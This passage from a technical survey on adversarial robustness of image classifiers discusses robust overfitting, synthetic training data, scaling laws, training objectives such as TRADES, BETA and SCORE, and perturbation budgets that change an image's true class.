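Rice and co-authors found the same pattern on three other image datasets and under $\ell_2$ attacks. Weight penalties and data augmentation did not do significantly better than stopping at the best point, and early stopping alone matched the gains of almost all the algorithms proposed since 2017. One of these was TRADES, a 2019 loss that adds a penalty to the clean cross-entropy when the predictions for the clean and attacked images differ. On RobustBench, TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% and the early-stopped model has 53.42%, though the early-stopped network is twice as wide.

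Since the CIFAR-10 training images don't conflict at this budget, a large network can learn a separate region around each one, and these regions need not extend to new images. That doesn't explain why the overfitting starts when the learning rate drops. Yifei Wang and co-authors proposed in 2023 that the smaller learning rate gives the network an advantage over the attack, so it begins to memorise features that don't carry over to test images. In 2022, Yu and co-authors traced the overfitting to training examples with a low adversarial loss. The two explanations are compatible, and both are supported by changes to the training procedure that reduced the overfitting.

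Before large synthetic datasets came into use, one successful remedy was adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand small harmful changes to its weights as well as its inputs. Its leaderboard entry has 56.17% robust accuracy, three points above TRADES with the same architecture and no extra data.

Huang and colleagues consider synthetic data the most effective remedy so far. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise and is trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. With one million synthetic images, doubling the length of training raised robust accuracy from 63.35% to 63.96%, whereas longer training on the original images alone would probably lower it. One conjecture is that synthetic images fill the space between real ones, which makes memorising each image's surroundings less useful. Another, from Huang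 and colleagues, is that synthetic images help partly because they are easier to classify.

They also use the diffusion model itself during training, adding a term that encourages the classifier's internal features for an attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's features for the same image. Without synthetic data, this raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. With 50 million synthetic images, it raised robust accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the benefits of the two uses of the diffusion model overlap.

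### How far scaling can go

RobustBench lists several versions of one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, which differ mainly in their training data:

| Extra training data for WideResNet-70-16 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Additional real images | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
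| 50 million images from a better generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Better images helped more than extra images, since the last row uses half as many as the row above. Training recipes also improved between these entries, so data may not explain the whole increase.

A larger network helps more when extra training data is available. Without extra data, a WideResNet-34-20 from the same 2020 paper reached 56.82% robust accuracy, almost as much as the far deeper network in the first row. With 100 million synthetic images, *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (2021) reports 58.50% for a network with about 11 million parameters, 63.38% for one with 36 million and 66.10% for one with 267 million.

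Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula to this joint effect. They trained eight WideResNets with between 6 and 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. One of their fits has the form

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

with $N$ parameters and $D$ images. $B$ and $E$ fall as the synthetic images get closer to the real distribution, and the loss is TRADES on attacked test images.

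The fit implies that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate, and that the 2023 record model was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this using the same training compute as that model. A network with less than a third of the parameters reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 model.

Because the constant $E$ doesn't vanish, the formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching this limit would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the 90% figure in its review of earlier work.

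To support this, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Some of the attacked images no longer clearly show the original object, which would limit any classifier's accuracy.

The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest training run in the study used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the estimate extrapolates over about nine orders of magnitude. The attack was also designed against the network, and people's accuracy could be lower against perturbations designed for them. $E$ describes one recipe, with one loss, one family of networks and one attack. A different recipe could have a lower limit on its loss, so 90% is not an estimate of the best robust accuracy possible for any classifier. The study does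 establish that more computation with this recipe would bring slow gains.

### Is the training objective itself at fault?

Ordinary adversarial training is a zero-sum game in which the attack maximises the same loss that the network minimises. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this is a mistake when the loss is only a surrogate for the number of errors.

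A suitably scaled surrogate loss is at least as large as the error on every example, so a low loss guarantees a low error. This makes the loss safe to minimise in training, but maximising it is not guaranteed to find an error, because the loss can be high when the prediction is right. Suppose one perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image gives the correct class a probability of 20% and each of the nine others about 9%, so the prediction is right and the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$. Another perturbation gives the correct class 45% and a wrong class 50%, which makes the prediction wrong but the cross-entropy only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore chooses the first perturbation and misses the error.

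Robey and colleagues therefore give the two players different objectives. Let $f_\theta(x)_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. The attack maximises the lead of the best wrong class,

$$\delta^* \in \arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{j\ne y}\;\big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big],$$

which is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. The network then minimises cross-entropy at $x+\delta^*$. In practice, the algorithm runs a separate gradient ascent for each wrong class and keeps the most harmful result. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), calls this method BETA. With ten classes, it needs nine searches per image.

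They report that the attack matches and sometimes outperforms the strongest existing ones, that the trained networks are about as robust as those from ordinary adversarial training, and that robust overfitting doesn't occur. If the last result holds for large networks, early stopping would become unnecessary.

The argument is correct, but it applies only to three or more classes. With two classes, any decreasing loss is highest where the margin $yf(x)$ is lowest, so maximising the loss also maximises the error. BETA doesn't fix the separate problem that convex losses are inconsistent, because the network still minimises cross-entropy. Comparable robustness also suggests that the wrong attack objective does little harm to ordinary training in practice. A search that maximises cross-entropy may usually find a misclassified image when one is within reach, though this isn't guaranteed.

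### Where the missing accuracy goes

The evidence for data is the strongest. For WideResNet-70-16, more and better training images coincided with a rise of 13.6 points. In an experiment by Rice and co-authors, early stopping added 8 points. Early stopping changes neither the network nor the loss, so training without it loses those 8 points by fitting a finite sample too closely.

With the same synthetic images, increasing the network's size from 11 to 267 million parameters gained 7.6 points. This measured gain doesn't separate what a small network can represent from what gradient descent can find in it. Nobody knows the lowest robust loss that any choice of weights could achieve for a network trained on hundreds of millions of images, so how the remaining error divides between the model class and the optimiser is conjecture.

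The inner search seems to contribute little once training avoids the single-step collapse. On CIFAR-100, moving from one step to ten gained about a point. All the attacks in these comparisons use gradients or simple random search, so that figure excludes any harm from perturbations they all miss.

Huang and colleagues list a direct comparison of two losses with 20 million synthetic images, in which a modified form of the TRADES penalty reached 67.75% and the original reached 67.31%. Both are surrogates of a similar kind, so this comparison doesn't measure what an adversarially consistent loss would gain. Such a loss might do worse, because it would be harder to optimise. The theory makes a large effect unlikely, since convex losses fail only when the attacked classes are tied, but no experiment at this scale has tested this prediction.

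The fitted formula of Bartoldson and colleagues also divides the loss. With their second-best generator and $10^{25}$ operations, it predicts a loss of 0.61, of which 0.56 would remain however large the network and dataset became. Perfect synthetic images would lower that remainder to 0.48. That 0.48 combines the effects of the choice of loss, the architecture, the optimiser and any error the perturbation set makes unavoidable, and the formula can't separate them. Lower bounds on the unavoidable error, computed from CIFAR-10 images, are zero at this perturbation budget, but they are too weak in 3,072 dimensions to show that this error is small.

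## Perturbation sets that reach across the true class boundary

Robust error compares the prediction on every perturbed input with the original label. This is reasonable if no allowed perturbation changes the true class. If the perturbation set is large enough that some perturbed inputs belong to another class, a classifier that labels those inputs correctly makes a robust error. The robust optimum may then give wrong answers, and better training would bring a model closer to that optimum.

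### Two intervals with a gap

Suppose half of all examples have label 0 and are uniform on $[-1,-0.1]$, and the other half have label 1 and are uniform on $[0.1,1]$. Any threshold between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ has zero clean error. With a budget of 0.3, the adversary can move a label-0 example from $-0.15$ to $0.15$, where every unperturbed example has label 1.

Each class has density $0.5/0.9 = 5/9$. A threshold $t$ between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ fails on label-0 examples above $t-0.3$ and label-1 examples below $t+0.3$, so its robust error is

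$$\tfrac59\big[(0.2-t)+(0.2+t)\big] = \tfrac29 \approx 0.222,$$

whatever $t$ is. No classifier does better. Pair each label-0 example $x$ between $-0.5$ and $-0.1$ with the label-1 example at $x+0.6$. The adversary can move both to their midpoint, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

Clean error is zero for thresholds between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ and rises to 0.056 at $-0.2$ and $0.2$. Frank points out that a deliberate choice among several robust optima can reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but robust error gives no reason to prefer one over another. (Convex losses are also inconsistent here, because the optimum isn't unique up to degeneracy.)

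As the budget grows, the lowest robust error becomes positive before any perturbation can change an example's true class. The perturbation sets of the two classes start to overlap at a budget of 0.1, half the width of the gap, but the adversary can't move an example into the other class's interval until the budget reaches 0.2. Between these budgets, every optimal threshold still lies in the gap and has no clean error.

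With unequal classes, the loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. If 60% of examples have label 0 and the budget is again 0.3, the best threshold is 0.2, which gives 17.8% robust error and 4.4% clean error. Every other robust Bayes classifier also misclassifies the label-1 examples between 0.1 and 0.2, because protecting the more common class requires predicting label 0 everywhere up to 0.2.

### Handwritten digits that change class

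In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether perturbations can change the true class of MNIST digits. They looked for "invariance adversarial examples", perturbed images whose true class changes while the model's prediction stays the same.

The automatic method takes a test image and searches for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the test image towards that digit as far as the budget allows. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand under the same limits. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. An attack counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

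| $\ell_\infty$ budget | New label, automatic changes | New label, changes by hand | Ordinary network agrees with people | Adversarially trained network agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The last two columns cover only images whose most common human label differed from the original label. The adversarially trained network used a budget of 0.3, so the images in the second row are outside the set it trained on. The samples are small, but every robust model in the study agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

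The study also tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under any $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images at this budget, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, agreement with people fell to 12%. The proof is still correct because it defines accuracy by the original label, even when people would label the altered image differently.

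Training at a smaller budget didn't remove the problem. Networks trained at 0.2 were still worse than the ordinary network on images altered at budgets of 0.3 and above. Excessive invariance therefore extended beyond the training budget, even though a network trained to be robust at 0.3 has very little useful robustness at 0.4.

### Why the dataset doesn't reveal the mistake

The earlier matching of 3s and 7s in MNIST produced almost no conflicts at budgets below 0.5. This is consistent with the human labels because the altered digits aren't in the dataset. MNIST contains centred, straightened digits, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite dataset of this kind might not include their altered images. A network can therefore have low robust error on both training and test data while misclassifying images that people find clear.

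They explain this with "overly robust features", which the adversary can't reverse and which predict the label in the dataset but not in the wider task. In their simplified model, the coordinate $x_1 = \pm 1/2$ determines the true class. Another coordinate, $x_2 = \pm 1$, agrees with the class almost always in the cleaned dataset but only slightly more often than chance outside it. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.99 can reverse $x_1$ but not $x_2$. A classifier that uses only $x_2$ therefore has high robust accuracy on the dataset, even though it ignores the coordinate that determines the class.

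### Leaving out perturbations that change the class

Pydi and Jog note that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. Several alternative definitions are designed to avoid rewarding wrong answers, and they lead to different optimal classifiers.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, use a reference classifier $g$, such as human judgement. A perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$ counts as adversarial for a classifier $f$ only if

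$$f(x)=g(x),\qquad g(x+\delta)=g(x),\qquad f(x+\delta)\ne g(x+\delta).$$

If a perturbation changes the reference label, this definition excludes it instead of giving it the new label. Adversarial risk is the probability that an example has a perturbation that meets this definition.

Suppose $g$ is a Bayes classifier and training minimises clean error plus any non-negative multiple of this adversarial risk. Suggala and colleagues prove that every minimiser is then a Bayes classifier, because $g$ has both the lowest possible clean error and zero adversarial risk. There is therefore no trade-off with clean accuracy. The result also holds for the logistic loss if the label probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 1/2.

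If the Bayes classifier is unique, ordinary training with unlimited data and an unrestricted model would also find it. Adversarial training can still help when several Bayes classifiers exist. For example, if the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace, gradient descent on the clean loss leaves the weights perpendicular to that subspace at their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have the lowest possible clean error and an adversarial risk of at least 95%.

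Training requires the value of $g$ at perturbed inputs, but a dataset contains labels only for the original inputs. The paper suggests using a pretrained model as a substitute for $g$. If this substitute isn't a Bayes classifier, a large weight on the adversarial term pulls the trained model towards the substitute's mistakes.

### A radius that adapts to the distance between classes

A single perturbation budget may be too large where the classes are close and smaller than necessary where they are far apart. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) instead gives each input its own region. For an input $x$ where label 1 is more likely, the region contains every point closer to $x$ than to any input where label 1 isn't more likely. Regions for the other class are defined the same way, with the labels exchanged.

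In the two-interval example, the region around $-0.1$ extends 0.1 towards the other class, and the region around $-1$ extends 0.55. A fixed radius that avoids all conflicts could be at most 0.1.

The target classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever there are data. Elsewhere, it assigns the Bayes label of the nearest point that has data, which puts the threshold at 0 in the example. Its accuracy under perturbations within these regions equals the Bayes classifier's clean accuracy. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri also prove that no classifier can keep this accuracy with strictly larger regions around every input. A different classifier may be more robust around some inputs if it is less robust around others.

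A nearest-neighbour classifier provably approaches this more robust version of the Bayes classifier without any adversarial examples. It takes a vote among the $k$ closest training examples, where $k$ must grow faster than $\log n$ but remain a vanishing share of the $n$ examples. Ordinary consistency only requires $k$ to grow without bound. The stronger condition is necessary because the vote must be right throughout a region, not just at a typical point. For example, if inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and an input $x$ has label 1 with probability $x$, a $k$ of order $\log n$ is too small. Some histogram classifiers approach the Bayes classifier on clean data but not the more robust version.

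### Penalising changes in the model's prediction

TRADES, which appeared among the methods for deep networks, separates clean errors from errors that the adversary causes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write robust error as clean error plus "boundary error", their name for $\epsilon$ times the nonlocal perimeter. For two classes, the training objective is

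$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(Yf(X)\big)+\max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon}\phi\big(f(X)f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

The first term fits the label at the original input. The second doesn't use the label and is large when the scores at $X$ and $X'$ have opposite signs. A smaller $\lambda$ makes this penalty stronger.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the choice with inputs uniform on $[0,1]$ whose labels alternate in strips of width $\epsilon$. The Bayes classifier has a clean error of 0% and a robust error of 100%. A constant classifier has 50% for both, which is the lowest possible robust error. According to the paper, the TRADES optimum approaches the Bayes classifier as $\lambda$ goes to infinity and the constant classifier as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The user can therefore choose a compromise by adjusting $\lambda$, but TRADES still penalises a model for changing its prediction where the true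 class changes.

Consistency alone isn't a sensible target. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that always predicting one class makes a classifier completely consistent, but its accuracy may be no better than one divided by the number of classes.

Suggala and colleagues prove when the compromise lowers clean accuracy, using error counts in place of losses. If some Bayes classifier is constant within $\epsilon$ of almost every example, minimising clean error plus any multiple of boundary error gives a Bayes classifier. If no Bayes classifier meets this condition, a large enough multiple gives a classifier with higher clean error. They tested this on two square clusters with 30% of the labels reversed, where the condition holds up to an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples reached the minimum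 clean error of 30% up to that budget, but could have higher clean error at larger budgets.

### Comparing the model with the true label probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, change the target at the perturbed input. Let $p(\cdot|x)$ be the true label probabilities at $x$ and $p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ the model's. The usual objective compares $p_\theta(\cdot|x')$ with $p(\cdot|x)$, so it encourages the model to give the same probabilities throughout the perturbation set. Their self-consistent robust error, or SCORE, compares both at $x'$:

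$$R_{\text{SCORE}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(p(\cdot|x'),\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)\Big].$$

Here $B(x)$ is the perturbation set around $x$, and $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. The optimum is $p_\theta = p$, and the most likely label under $p$ is the Bayes label. Ordinary cross-entropy training has the same optimum given unlimited data. Pang and colleagues expect the worst-case version to help with finite samples, and illustrate this using a one-dimensional example with six training points.

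Optimising SCORE directly requires knowing how the true probabilities change with the input. Pang and colleagues avoid this by choosing a $D$ that satisfies the triangle inequality. Let $R_{\text{usual}}$ be the usual objective with this $D$, and let $C$ be the average largest change in $p$ within a perturbation set. Then

$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\;R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\;R_{\text{usual}}+C.$$

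Since $C$ doesn't depend on the model, lowering the usual objective lowers an upper bound on SCORE. They therefore keep the usual form of training but replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure implicit in cross-entropy, with squared error. Their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time.

That success doesn't mean training approaches $p$. In the two-interval example, let $D$ be the absolute difference in the probability of label 1, and extend the true labels into the gap with a boundary at 0. The thresholds at 0 and 0.2 both minimise the usual objective, at 0.222, so minimising the upper bound can't distinguish them. But SCORE is zero for the threshold at 0 and 0.333 for the one at 0.2.

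In the same example, the choice of target affects the optimum. In this table, $w$ is the weight on boundary error when the objective counts errors. The comparison includes only thresholds and constant classifiers.

| Objective at a budget of 0.3 | Optimal threshold |
|---|---|
| Robust error | Anywhere from $-0.2$ to $0.2$ |
| Clean error plus $w$ times boundary error, $0<w<1$ | Anywhere from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ |
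| The same, $1<w<2.67$ | $-0.2$ or $0.2$ |
| The same, $w>2.67$ | None: a constant classifier is best |
| Suggala and colleagues, with a reference threshold at 0 | 0 |
| Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri | 0 |
| SCORE, with true labels extended as above | 0 |

The last three objectives recover the Bayes classifier, which isn't always what a user wants. In the Gaussian example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 0.2 moves nearly half of all examples from the correct side of the Bayes boundary to the other. If the Bayes classifier defines the true class, these are real class changes and the model's predictions should change too, but if people judge the class by the strong coordinate, they are the errors that adversarial training is supposed to prevent.

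### Do the usual budgets reach across the boundary?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the distance between images from different classes in four datasets. It calls a dataset $r$-separated if images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and found values of $r$ well above the usual attack budgets. According to the summary of these measurements in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), $r$ is normally three to seven times the budget. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a factor of three would mean that any two images from different classes differ by at least 48/255 in at least one colour value.

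Separation makes perfect clean and robust accuracy possible on those images. A classifier can score each class by the distance to that class's nearest image, divided by $r$, and predict the class with the lowest score. At an image in the dataset, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score. The paper concludes that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent for such data, and presents networks that do well on both for some of the datasets.

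However, measuring separation in a sample doesn't establish separation in the population, because random points in high dimensions are far apart even when their labels are pure noise. It also doesn't show that the true class stays the same throughout each perturbation set, as the altered MNIST digits demonstrate.

Human judgements provide more direct evidence on the second problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study by Sharif and co-authors in which $\ell_\infty$ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. That is about three times the usual budget of 8/255, and Suggala and colleagues considered it unclear whether the true class can change at the usual budget. In a later labelling exercise, Bartoldson and colleagues found that some images attacked at 8/255 no longer clearly showed the original object. The usual budget therefore seems too large for some images, though probably not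 for most.

Pang and colleagues describe the dispute over the trade-off between accuracy and robustness as unresolved, with proofs of a trade-off in simple cases and arguments against it based on separation and smoothness. More recently, Morris and colleagues argued that flexible classifiers need to give up little accuracy for robustness. They measure accuracy by the distance between decision boundaries. Their bounds contain unknown constants, so they don't determine how much accuracy is lost at a perturbation size of 8/255.

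Experiments don't show that robustness at this budget must reduce clean accuracy either. Frank cites an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with over 99% clean accuracy, while the robust transformer of Huang and colleagues reached 95.13%. Better training data and architectures have narrowed this gap without changing the perturbation set, so at least part of the earlier loss was avoidable. Some robust error may be unavoidable even if robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy, as in the two-interval example at budgets between 0.1 and 0.2.

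### Robustness to several norms at once

A real adversary is not limited to perturbations bounded in one norm, so a natural response is to train against a union of perturbation sets. One way to do this is to run a separate attack for each set and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. An example counts as an error if any of the attacks succeeds.

The Gaussian example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates shows what this can cost. Suppose the adversary may use either an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 or an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.5. The $\ell_\infty$ attack exploits the many weak coordinates, while the $\ell_1$ attack does best to concentrate on the strong one. For a linear classifier, the worst attack from the union lowers the score by

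$$\max\big(0.2\,\|w\|_1,\;0.5\,\|w\|_\infty\big).$$

Minimising the resulting error gives a compromise between the two single-norm optima:

| Linear classifier optimised for | Each weak weight, relative to the strong one | Error under $\ell_\infty$ attack | Error under $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ attacks | 0 | 0.212 | 0.309 |
| $\ell_1$ attacks | 0.2 | 0.704 | 0.132 |
| Both | 0.015 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

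Optimising for $\ell_1$ attacks makes the classifier worse than guessing under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Training on the union of the two attacks avoids that failure, but nearly doubles the error under $\ell_1$ attacks compared with the classifier optimised for $\ell_1$ alone. With a nonlinear classifier, the two attacks may succeed on different examples, so the error under the union can exceed the larger of the two separate errors.

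Tramèr and colleagues cite several studies from 2019 in which training for one norm reduced robustness to other small perturbations. In their own experiment, they found that excessive invariance also carries over between norms. They altered a median of 25 pixels per digit, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, and at least 70% of people agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 images. On the images whose label changed, an ordinary network gave the same label as people 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and 27% for one trained against $\ell_2$ attacks. Neither adversarially trained network had trained on this type of change.

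### Sets based on human perception

Adding more norms doesn't fix the basic mismatch between the size of a change and its effect on what an image shows. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch in which an $\ell_2$ change of size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of this size will miss the pineapple, but a smaller budget excludes harmless noise that the classifier should also ignore.

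A perceptual perturbation set would instead contain all images that a person would judge similar to the original. To avoid the mismatch completely, the distance that defines the set would have to place every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using it would make no mistakes. An approximate perceptual distance may still be useful, but training will again give the model wrong targets wherever that distance is small between images of different classes.

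A more modest approach is to include changes that people already know to be harmless. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks against small rotations and shifts combined with $\ell_\infty$ noise. As the noise budget grew towards 0.4, the networks became less accurate under the combined attack, which makes an excessive budget easier to notice. Their labels for the altered digits also matched people's labels more often than those of networks trained against noise alone. But at large noise budgets, they matched less often than the labels of a network with no adversarial training.
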